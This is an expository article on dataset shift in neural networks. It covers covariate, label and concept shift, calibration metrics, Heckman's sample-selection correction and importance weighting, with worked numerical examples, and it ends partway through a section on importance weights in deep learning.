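# Dataset shift in neural networks: loss of accuracy, overconfidence, and the Bayesian and Gaussian-process alternatives

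## Training data, test data and the ways they can differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in a model's training data and the one where people later use the model. For example, hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become more or less common, or spammers change their wording, and a classifier that did well in development begins to make more mistakes. Other names for the problem include concept drift, population drift and changing environments. The term "dataset shift" comes from the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), whose opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, set out the main types.

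Along with each prediction, a neural network outputs a number that users tend to read as the probability that the prediction is right. Under dataset shift, the predictions usually get worse, but this number often stays high.

### Learning from a sample

Supervised learning starts from n pairs of an input x and a label y. The input might be a photograph of a skin lesion, and the label "melanoma" or "benign". A model f with adjustable parameters θ (in a network, the weights) turns x into a prediction, and a loss function L measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest loss is zero for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Developers want a low risk, which is the expected loss over all the pairs that could turn up:

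R(θ) = ∫ L(y, f(x, θ)) p(x, y) dx dy

Nobody knows p(x, y), so training minimises the average loss on the sample instead:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, θ))

If the pairs are independent draws from p, the average loss of a fixed model on fresh draws approaches its risk as the number of draws grows. The average loss on the training pairs tends to understate the risk, because training chooses θ to make that average small, so developers hold some pairs back. A low average on the held-back pairs is evidence of low risk only under p. Replacing p(x, y) in the integral with another distribution q(x, y) gives a different quantity, which the sample does not estimate. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) states that if the two distributions may differ in any way at all, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how they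 differ. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) starts from the question of when a classifier trained on one distribution will do well on another.

In everyday machine learning, the "test set" is the held-back part of the original data, so it has the same distribution as the training set. In the literature on shift, "test" usually means the data on which people use the model, and it has that meaning from here on.

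For a problem with K classes, the last layer of a network outputs K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest output, and that output, here 0.67, is its confidence. The outputs add up to one for any input, whether the photograph shows a lesion or a shoe. A network in ordinary use also has one fixed set of weights, so the same input always gives the same outputs. Such a deterministic network doesn't show how much other networks that fit the training data equally well would disagree with it.

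### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The rules of probability allow two factorings of a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of the input given the label. The standard types of shift are defined by which factor of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes between training and test data. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the competing definitions, some of them contradictory, and proposed the versions that most authors now use.

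In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much. It does not change the risk of a person with given habits, so a correct model of p(y|x) stays correct. (Storkey sets passive smoking aside. A real ban would reduce it and so would alter p(y|x) a little, which is a fair warning about how often the pure case occurs.)

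Accuracy can fall under covariate shift even for a perfect model. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the label switches from one class to the other around x = 0. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the test inputs around −1 and 1. More of the test inputs lie near the boundary, where the label is uncertain, so even the best possible classifier makes more errors on them. Castro and colleagues note that an imperfect model also has no guaranteed performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

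Label shift is the mirror image: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift, and in medicine the usual term is prevalence shift. Suppose that a sign on a scan appears in 90% of patients with a disease and in 10% of patients without it. In the training data half of the patients are ill, and Bayes' rule gives a patient with the sign a 90% probability of illness. Now use the model for screening in a population where one person in ten is ill. The disease looks exactly as it did before, but the probability becomes

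(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Label shift changes p(y|x), which is what a classifier learns. If the new class prevalence p(y) is known, one can easily correct the classifier by putting it into Bayes' rule; otherwise one must first infer it from the unlabelled test inputs.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which some health centres use slightly different grading scales, so the same image would tend to receive different labels at different centres. A revised diagnostic guideline has the same effect. Collecting more images does not help, because the change is in how they are labelled. Without an assumption about how the labelling changed, someone has to relabel part of the data.

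| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Distribution of inputs | Probability of each label given the input | A smoking ban changes habits |
| Label shift | Distribution of labels | Distribution of inputs within each class | A disease is rarer where the model is in use |
| Concept shift | Probability of each label given the input | Distribution of inputs | Two centres grade the same image differently |

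Which type of shift can occur depends partly on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift to problems in which the label causes the input. The same skin lesion photographs can belong to either kind of problem, depending on the label. If the label is a biopsy result, the cancer causes the lesion's appearance, but if it is a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, the photograph causes the label.

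Real cases do not always fit a single category. A new scanner changes how anatomy turns into pixels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists differences between scanners as a common cause of covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues put them in a separate class, acquisition shift, because the patients may be the same. Several factors can also change together, a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve at the time. The classification matters in practice because, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that reduce the harm from a change of scanner fail when prevalence changes instead.

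### Unfamiliar inputs, with and without a right answer

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. It may still belong to one of the classes the network was trained on, or it may belong to none of them, and the two cases call for different measurements. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested both cases with networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They first tested the networks on rotated and displaced digits. A rotated 4 is still a 4, so one can count errors and compare them with the networks' confidence. They also tested the networks on Not-MNIST, a set of images of letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so one can't measure accuracy and can only check whether the predicted probabilities are suitably spread out.

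Image benchmarks often use the second situation, while clinical problems tend to look more like the first. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) studied the prediction of death in intensive care, where every patient either survives or dies, however unusual the case. Their OOD inputs were groups of patients missing from the training data, such as newborns or people with epilepsy. They use "covariate shift" for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) stays fixed, and acknowledge in a footnote that others define it more narrowly. This report uses the narrower definition.

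### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. With finite data, one cannot check every confidence value separately, so the expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence. The ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

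For example, a classifier might predict whether each of ten patients has a disease. Four of its five predictions with confidence 0.95 are right, as are two of the three with confidence 0.75 and one of the two with confidence 0.55. The calculation below uses bins of width 0.2.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
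| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. In every bin confidence exceeds accuracy, so the classifier is overconfident throughout.

Two other measures score each prediction using the probability p that the classifier gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, and averaging over classes as Ovadia and colleagues do, it is (1 − p)² per prediction. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p. Lower is better for both. The ten predictions have an average Brier score of 0.21 and an average NLL of 0.66. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. If the one wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.95 had instead had a confidence of 0.999, its Brier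 score would have risen from 0.90 to 1.00, but its NLL would have risen from 3.0 to 6.9.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Suppose that five of the ten patients are ill, and that a second classifier answers "ill, 0.5" for every patient. It is right half the time with confidence 0.5, so its ECE is exactly zero, even though it cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Its Brier score of 0.25 and NLL of 0.69 are both worse than those of the first classifier. A low ECE therefore means little without accuracy or a proper score.

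A network can be poorly calibrated even without dataset shift. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using test images from the training distribution. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this overconfidence to the training loss, usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further only by making the network more confident in its answers. In one of their runs, the NLL on test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

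Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. In the scan example, a network that outputs 0.9 for patients with the sign is perfectly calibrated where half of all patients are ill. In the screening programme, the same network with unchanged weights still outputs 0.9 for patients with the sign, but only half of them are ill.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, two intensive-care patients may have identical records for their first 48 hours, yet one survives and the other dies. More records of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Ulmer and colleagues mention models built before the COVID-19 outbreak, whose training data might not have included patients with the new combinations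 of symptoms.

A single softmax output cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An output of 0.5 might mean that half of such patients die, or that the training data included no such patients. Telling these apart requires several candidate models, for instance drawn from a probability distribution over the network's weights. If every candidate outputs 0.5, the usual formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. If half output 0 and half output 1, the average is still 0.5, but the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic because the candidates disagree.

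Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, dispute how cleanly the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. They point out that in the last case only two models remain plausible, so a rival definition, which counts plausible models, puts epistemic uncertainty near zero. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, which means that in practice the two estimates measured nearly the same thing.

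The aleatoric part can shrink too, since a further blood test might distinguish the two patients with identical records. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, allows for this possibility.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) objects to equating epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty, using an example that bears directly on dataset shift. Every training input is x = 0, where labels are coin flips, and the label at x = 1 is a hidden bit that has no influence at x = 0. The uncertainty at x = 1 is wholly epistemic by the usual formula, yet no amount of further data at x = 0 reduces it, while a single label at x = 1 removes it. If a small fraction η of the training inputs did fall at x = 1, the number of samples needed to remove the uncertainty would grow as 1/η. The example is artificial, but it captures what happens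 when test inputs lie where training inputs do not. It suggests a more modest reading of "reducible", as reducible by data from the relevant part of the input space.

### Accuracy and confidence under shift

If a network's outputs equalled p(y|x) at every possible input, covariate shift towards harder cases would lower its accuracy, but its confidence would fall by the same amount, so a doctor reading the outputs would be warned. Actual networks fit p(y|x) only roughly, and mainly where they had training data. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the methods they tried on digits gave high-confidence predictions for the letters. We therefore need to explain both why accuracy falls under shift, often by more than the difficulty of the new inputs would account for, and why confidence may not fall with it.

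## Heckman's account of selection bias

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan, and a hospital follows the course of a disease only in the patients it admits. These decisions determine who enters the data, so the training distribution can differ from the distribution in use even if nothing in the world has changed. Econometricians studied this kind of dataset shift long before machine learning researchers did. The standard treatment is economist James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1977), which *Econometrica* published in 1979.

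### The wages of people who do not work

Suppose that an economist wants to know how education affects the wages women could earn. Survey data contain wages only for women who have jobs. In Heckman's model, a woman works if employers offer her more than her reservation wage, which is the value she places on her own time. The working women are therefore not a random sample. The model has two equations:

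y = xβ + u

y is observed only if zγ + v > 0

Here y is the wage, x contains the recorded characteristics that affect it, such as education, and z contains those that affect whether a woman works, such as education and the number of young children. Everything else that affects the wage goes into u, and everything else that affects the decision to work goes into v. Heckman assumes that u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations σ and 1, and correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, women who work despite characteristics that make it unlikely tend to earn more than their recorded characteristics would predict.

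What is the average wage among the women who work? Under joint normality, the average u among women with a given v is ρσv, so we need the average v among women with v > −zγ. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function, this is

E[v | v > −zγ] = ∫ t φ(t) dt / Φ(zγ) = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ) = λ(zγ)

where the integral runs from −zγ to infinity. It equals φ(zγ) because the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), and the denominator Φ(zγ) is the probability of working. Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Multiplying by ρσ gives

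E[y | x, z, selected] = xβ + ρσ λ(zγ)

The last term is the selection bias. It is zero if ρ = 0 and shrinks towards zero as selection becomes certain. The table below uses ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and, for simplicity, a single characteristic x that raises both the outcome and the chance of selection, with xβ = zγ = x.

| x | Share selected | λ | Bias | True average of y | Average of y among the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
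| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 | −1 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 |

The bias is largest where selection is rarest, so it makes the slope of the predictions wrong as well as their level. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the average among the selected rises by 0.69 per unit of x, whereas the true slope is 1.

Heckman saw that this is an ordinary omitted-variable problem. A regression on the selected cases includes x but leaves out λ(zγ), so the coefficients of included variables correlated with λ(zγ) reflect its effect, even if those variables have no effect on the outcome. The manual page for *heckman*, the command that fits the model in the statistics program Stata, uses an invented dataset of 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. In the fitted model, wages depend only on education and age, while marriage and children raise the chance of working. A 30-year-old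 with 12 years of education has an expected hourly wage of 18.8, whether or not she is married or has children. The estimates imply a 23% chance that she works if she is unmarried and childless, and a 72% chance if she is married with two children. Among women who do work, the formula above gives average wages of 24.3 for the first group and 20.7 for the second. Someone who looked only at working women would conclude that a husband and two children lower a woman's wage by 3.6 an hour. Heckman similarly warns that a wage gap between working women with and without children is not necessarily evidence of discrimination.

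### The two-step estimator

If λ is a missing variable, one can estimate it and put it back. Heckman's procedure works as follows.

1. Fit a probit model, which sets the probability of selection to Φ(zγ), to everyone in the survey, including the women without jobs. This gives an estimate of γ.
2. Use that estimate to compute λ(zγ) for each woman who works.
3. Regress y on x and λ, using only the women who work. The coefficients on x estimate β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.
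4. Correct the standard errors. The usual formulas treat λ as known, but, as the lecture slides NYU Stern's *Econometrics I 19* point out, it is itself an estimate.

The wage predicted for a woman drawn at random from the population is then xβ, without the λ term. Maximum likelihood instead fits both equations at once, which uses the data more efficiently. In Stata's example the two methods nearly agree. The estimate of ρ is 0.67 with two steps and 0.70 with maximum likelihood, and a year of education adds 0.98 or 0.99 to the hourly wage.

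Heckman applied the method to 1,735 married women aged 30 to 44, of whom 812 worked in 1966. He found little evidence of selection bias in the wage equation, but considerable evidence of it in the equation for hours of work. One can therefore infer little about the size of the bias from the presence of a selection process.

The first step requires data on the people who were not selected. Heckman calls a sample "censored" if one can estimate the probability of selection from it, and "truncated" if one can't. A bank that keeps its rejected applications has a censored sample. A collection of photographs from the web is usually truncated, since nobody has a list of the photographs people didn't post. Correcting for selection in a truncated sample requires outside information about the probability of selection.

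### Selection on observed and on unobserved causes

Machine learning papers often cite Heckman and then turn to methods for a different problem. Let s = 1 mean that a case enters the training data. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, s = 1) = p(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x)

If selection depends on x alone, the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves only covariate shift. Bianca Zadrozny's 2004 work on classifiers under sample selection bias concentrates on this case. Giving each training case an importance weight, the ratio of test to training density at x, restores the right mix of inputs. (If selection depends on the label alone, the result is label shift.)

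If selection also depends on unrecorded causes of y, the probabilities do not cancel, and p(y|x) in the training data differs from p(y|x) in the population. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and 50 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and is a fairly good judge of character, so she accepts 40 of the 50 who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would not. In the bank's data, 80% of these borrowers repay. Weights based on x cannot change that figure, because all 50 borrowers have the same x and therefore the same weight. More data collected in the same way would make the bank more confident in the 80% estimate without correcting it.

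Selection bias can make a network overconfident as well as inaccurate. A network trained on the bank's records would give these applicants a 0.8 probability of repaying. It would appear well calibrated on held-back loans, because the loan officer selected those borrowers too. But if the bank replaced the officer with the network, only half of these applicants would repay.

*Improved Transferability of Data‐Driven Damage Models Through Sample Selection Bias Correction*, a paper on predicting typhoon damage, cites Heckman but sets his correction aside because it applies only to linear regression. It instead uses methods that match the training inputs to the test inputs. These may well suit its problem, which is to predict the damage from an extreme typhoon using a model fitted to moderate ones. But it misses the more important difference, which is that these methods correct p(x), while Heckman's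 method corrects p(y|x).

### Assumptions behind the correction

The formula for λ comes from the normal distribution, and *Symmetric generalized Heckman models* (2022) warns that departures from normality may distort the results. It proposes a wider family of symmetric distributions and lets σ and ρ vary with the recorded characteristics. *Bayesian variable selection in sample selection models using spike-and-slab priors* reviews other extensions that use mixtures of normal distributions or a bivariate t distribution, which allows for more extreme values. *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025), by Eoghan O'Neill, replaces the linear equations with sums of decision trees.

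Heckman's method also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, which is a harder requirement to meet. Economists call this variable an instrument, and call the assumption that it has no effect on the outcome an exclusion restriction. In the wage example, the usual choice is the number of children at home. Without an instrument, λ is a function of the same variables as xβ, and the regression can separate the two only because λ is curved and xβ is linear. In the table above, λ falls by 0.73 between x = −1 and x = 0 and by 0.51 between x = 0 and x = 1, so a straight line comes fairly close to it, which makes the estimates unstable. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) cites a simulation in which ordinary least squares on the biased sample did better than Heckman-type models without a valid instrument. According to Stata's manual, estimates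 that depend on the shape of the equations alone are hard to take seriously, because theory gives no firm reason to expect that shape.

*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) argues that neither joint normality nor an instrument is necessary. However, its method still relies partly on an assumption about shape, because it keeps the outcome equation linear. That is little help with a neural network, which is attractive mainly because it can fit almost any function of x. Without an instrument, a flexible network can fit xβ + ρσλ as a single curve, and we cannot tell from the selected outcomes how much of that curve is bias.

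Developers can also leave the bias uncorrected and examine how large it might be. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) does this for selection that depends on unobserved factors. The sensitivity analysis gives a range of answers under different assumptions about how strong those factors are. I expect this to be the more honest option for many developers, because they have no instrument.

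### Neural networks with a selection equation

Kahng, Do and Zhong (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, applied Heckman's idea to domain generalisation, which means training on data from several sources, such as hospitals, and predicting well in a new one. They treat each source as a non-random sample from one common population, with selection probabilities that depend on both the inputs and the outcome. Their method learns these probabilities together with the outcome, and they prove that under certain conditions it has a lower risk than ordinary training. That risk is averaged over the common population, so a low value does not guarantee good predictions in a new hospital, which has its own selection process.

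*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests the correction more directly. Howe replaced xβ with a neural network and kept a linear selection equation. In the simulation, the chance of selection fell from about 95% to 5% as x rose, and the errors had a correlation ρ of up to 0.9. Howe measured how often 90% prediction intervals contained new outcomes from the population, in the region where at most 30% of cases had entered the training data. Each method averaged several networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.9, with bias in units of y, whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

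| Method | Instrument available | Coverage of 90% intervals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected networks | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Reweighting with the exact selection probabilities | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman correction, two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman correction, two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman correction, maximum likelihood | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The uncorrected networks all converged on the same wrong function, so the spread between their predictions did not reveal the error. When Howe set ρ to zero, the networks predicted well in the same region, so a shortage of data did not cause the error.

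Reweighting made matters worse, and the earlier numbers show how this can happen. Take two equally large groups with the same x, whose instrument values put zγ at −1 and 1, giving biases of 0.76 and 0.14. Few members of the first group enter the sample, so the average bias among the selected is only 0.24. Weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability gives both groups equal influence and raises the average bias to 0.45. The cases with the largest weights were the least likely to be selected, and they also have the most unusual errors.

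The last row of the table shows that high coverage does not guarantee accurate predictions. Without an instrument, the maximum likelihood networks' predictions differed so much from one another that their intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes, even though the predictions were far off. With an instrument, Howe still had to hold ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. Otherwise, the outcome network absorbed the correction and the estimate of ρ fell towards zero. The two-step version did not have this problem.

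The simulation favours the correction because the simulated errors follow exactly the distribution the correction assumes. Howe also used two real datasets, on Californian house prices and wine quality, and hid half of the outcomes by a rule that again included an instrument. In the rarely selected regions, the two-step correction had calibration errors of 0.051 and 0.138, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 for uncorrected networks and 0.026 and 0.049 for networks trained on the complete data. No method reached 90% coverage in these regions.

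The classical model is harder to apply to real selection processes. Howe fitted it to published benchmark results, which researchers report only for the datasets they choose. There was no instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation ended at its limits, 1 or −1. According to Stata's manual, such a result gives little support for using the model.

Howe suggests looking for instruments in the record of how each case entered the data, such as the sensor, site or annotator. These need care because they can also affect the label. In Castro and colleagues' example of health centres with different grading scales, the centre influences both which patients enter the data and what grade an image receives. Deliberate randomness is safer. If a bank approves some applications by lottery, for example, it knows that the lottery has no effect on who repays.

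## Importance weighting for covariate shift

If selection depends only on the recorded inputs, developers can use importance weights instead of Heckman's correction. These weights make each training example count more or less in the loss, depending on how common its input is where people will use the model.

### From test risk to weighted training risk

The aim is a low risk under the test distribution:

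R_test(θ) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x, θ)) p(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by the training density turns this into

R_test(θ) = ∫∫ w(x) L(y, f(x, θ)) p(y|x) p_train(x) dy dx, where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

This is an expectation over the training distribution. The average of w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, θ)) over the training pairs therefore estimates the test risk without using test labels.

Suppose that 80% of the patients in a classifier's training data are under 60, but only 50% of the patients it is used on are. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older patients a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, its error rate on the training mix is 8%. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which is its error rate in use.

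Besides covariate shift, the derivation assumes that p_train(x) is positive wherever p_test(x) is. If a hospital's training data include no newborns, a model can't learn about newborns from reweighted data on adults. The weighted average leaves out the newborns' share of the risk, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing.

### Misspecified models

Even when p(y|x) is the same everywhere, the mix of inputs can affect what a model learns. Hidetoshi Shimodaira explained in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (2000) that this happens when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces p(y|x). Such a model must make errors on some inputs, and the mix of inputs determines which errors add least to the average loss. If the model is correctly specified, the setting that reproduces p(y|x) is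 the best one for every mix of inputs, so training converges to it with or without weights.

The best straight-line fit to the curve y = x² depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), the best line is flat, at y = 1. If the test inputs follow N(2, 1), the best line for them is y = 4x − 3. On the test inputs, the flat line has a mean squared error of 34, compared with 2 for the steep line. More training data does not correct this, because unweighted training converges to the flat line. Importance weighting makes it converge to the steep line instead.

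### The cost in variance

Weighted training reaches the right line only slowly, because few training inputs lie near 2 and these few dominate the average. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. It equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others combined. Because the weights average 1 over the training distribution, n_eff/n approaches 1/E[w²] in large samples.

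For training inputs from N(0, 1) and test inputs from N(m, 1), the weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

E[w²] = exp(−m²) E[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

The effective share is therefore exp(−m²), which is 37% for m = 1 and 1.8% for m = 2. With several independent inputs, the shares multiply. A shift of 0.5 in one input leaves an effective share of 78%, but the same shift in each of 20 inputs leaves exp(−5), or 0.7%, so a training set of 10,000 examples has an effective size of about 67.

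Shimodaira's compromise is to use w(x)^λ, with a flattening exponent λ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, these flattened weights are the right ones for test inputs from N(λm, 1), so λ = 0.5 aims at a distribution halfway between training and test. The effective share rises to exp(−λ²m²). For the line fitted to x² with m = 2, this gives:

| λ | Line learned from unlimited data | Mean squared error on test inputs | Effective share of the sample |
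|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 | 34 | 100% |
| 0.5 | y = 2x | 7 | 37% |
| 1 | y = 4x − 3 | 2 | 1.8% |

The third column shows only the bias, since it assumes unlimited data. With a small sample, the variance at λ = 1 can easily outweigh the remaining difference between 7 and 2. The best λ depends on the sample, so developers need a way to choose it.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose such a setting. It splits the training data into k parts, trains on all but one, and measures the loss on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the losses. The held-out parts come from the training distribution, so the average estimates the training risk. In the example above, the ranking of the two lines reverses on training inputs from N(0, 1), where the flat line has an error of 2 and the steep line an error of 34. Ordinary cross-validation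 would therefore select the flat line, which is the worst one for the test inputs.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed a small change:

1. For each candidate λ, train on all but one of the parts, with weights w(x)^λ.
2. Multiply each loss on the part left out by the full weight w(x), whatever the value of λ.
3. Average these weighted losses over all the parts, and choose the λ with the lowest average.

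Their proof that this works is short. Suppose each part is a single example. The fitted model does not depend on the example left out, so by the identity above, the expected weighted loss on that example is the model's test risk. Averaging over training sets gives exactly the expected test risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof places no condition on the loss, the model or the training method, so it covers neural networks too. However, it assumes that w is known and does not address the variance of the estimate.

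Sugiyama and colleagues ran a regression simulation in which they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. By the formula for E[w²], full weighting reduces the effective sample size to 6.7% of the 150 points, or about ten. In the classification simulation, they fitted a linear boundary to 500 points in two dimensions. The table gives the average test errors over 1,000 runs of each simulation, with λ chosen from 0, 0.1, …, 1.

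| Simulation | Best λ in hindsight | λ from weighted cross-validation | λ from ordinary cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.356 |
| Classification (error rate) | 9.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |

These runs used the true densities. Estimating them from data made the errors only slightly larger, but density estimation is easy with just one or two input dimensions.

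Sugiyama and colleagues also tried the method on brain-computer interfaces, which use electrodes on the scalp to detect, for instance, whether a person is preparing to move the left or right hand. Brain signals drift between sessions, so they estimated the test density from unlabelled signals in the first half of a later session and tested on the second half. The 14 datasets came from five people, and each dataset had 280 training examples and two to six input dimensions. Weighted cross-validation did better than an unweighted classifier in five datasets, worse in one and equally well in eight. It did better than ordinary cross-validation in three and worse in none.

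The gains were small. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the error rate was 19.6% without weights, 18.9% with weighted cross-validation and 18.2% with the best λ in hindsight. The largest gain, from 22.5% to 17.5%, was on a test set of only 30 examples. On the dataset with by far the largest estimated shift, weighted cross-validation selected λ = 0, which is the same as using no weights.

### Estimating the weights

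Developers have samples of training and test inputs but know neither density. They could estimate both densities and divide, but *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) warns that density estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, and that division magnifies their errors where the training density is close to zero. The ratio can also be simpler than the densities, as when two complicated densities are equal and the ratio is 1 everywhere. Several methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

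Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, finds weights that make the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs on average. A simple version would match the mean and variance of each input. The full method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to match a much larger set of averages. The method also keeps each weight between zero and an upper limit, and the average weight close to 1.

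Sugiyama and other colleagues presented another method in 2007, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). It models the weight function ŵ(x) as a sum of bumps centred on test inputs. If ŵ is right, ŵ(x) p_train(x) equals the test density. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

KL(p_test ‖ ŵ p_train) = constant − E_test[log ŵ(x)]

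KLIEP maximizes the average of log ŵ over the test inputs, where ŵ is the estimated importance weight, while holding the average of ŵ over the training inputs at 1. Without that constraint, doubling ŵ would always increase the test average. Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the squared error of ŵ instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A third approach needs only an ordinary classifier. Developers pool the inputs, label each one "training" or "test", and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it gives an input a probability c(x) of being a test input, Bayes' rule gives

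w(x) = (n_train / n_test) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With equally large samples, an output of 0.8 means a weight of 4. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) prefers this approach on the grounds that the direct estimators perform poorly in high dimensions. But if the classifier is overconfident, the weights will be wrong too. For example, an output of 0.99 where 0.9 would be right gives a weight of 99 instead of 9. A classifier that separates the two samples perfectly gives weights near zero or infinity, which at least indicates that the samples barely overlap.

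Much of the theory assumes either that the density ratio has an upper bound or that it is known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Even the normal example violates the first assumption, since exp(mx − m²/2) grows without limit. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds that unbounded ratios are quite common and derives error bounds for them, which depend crucially on how fast the ratio grows in the tails.

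### Weights that fade during training

Shimodaira's argument is about models that must make some errors on the training data, but a large network often makes none. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs, as expected. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had vanished for most of the weights they tried.

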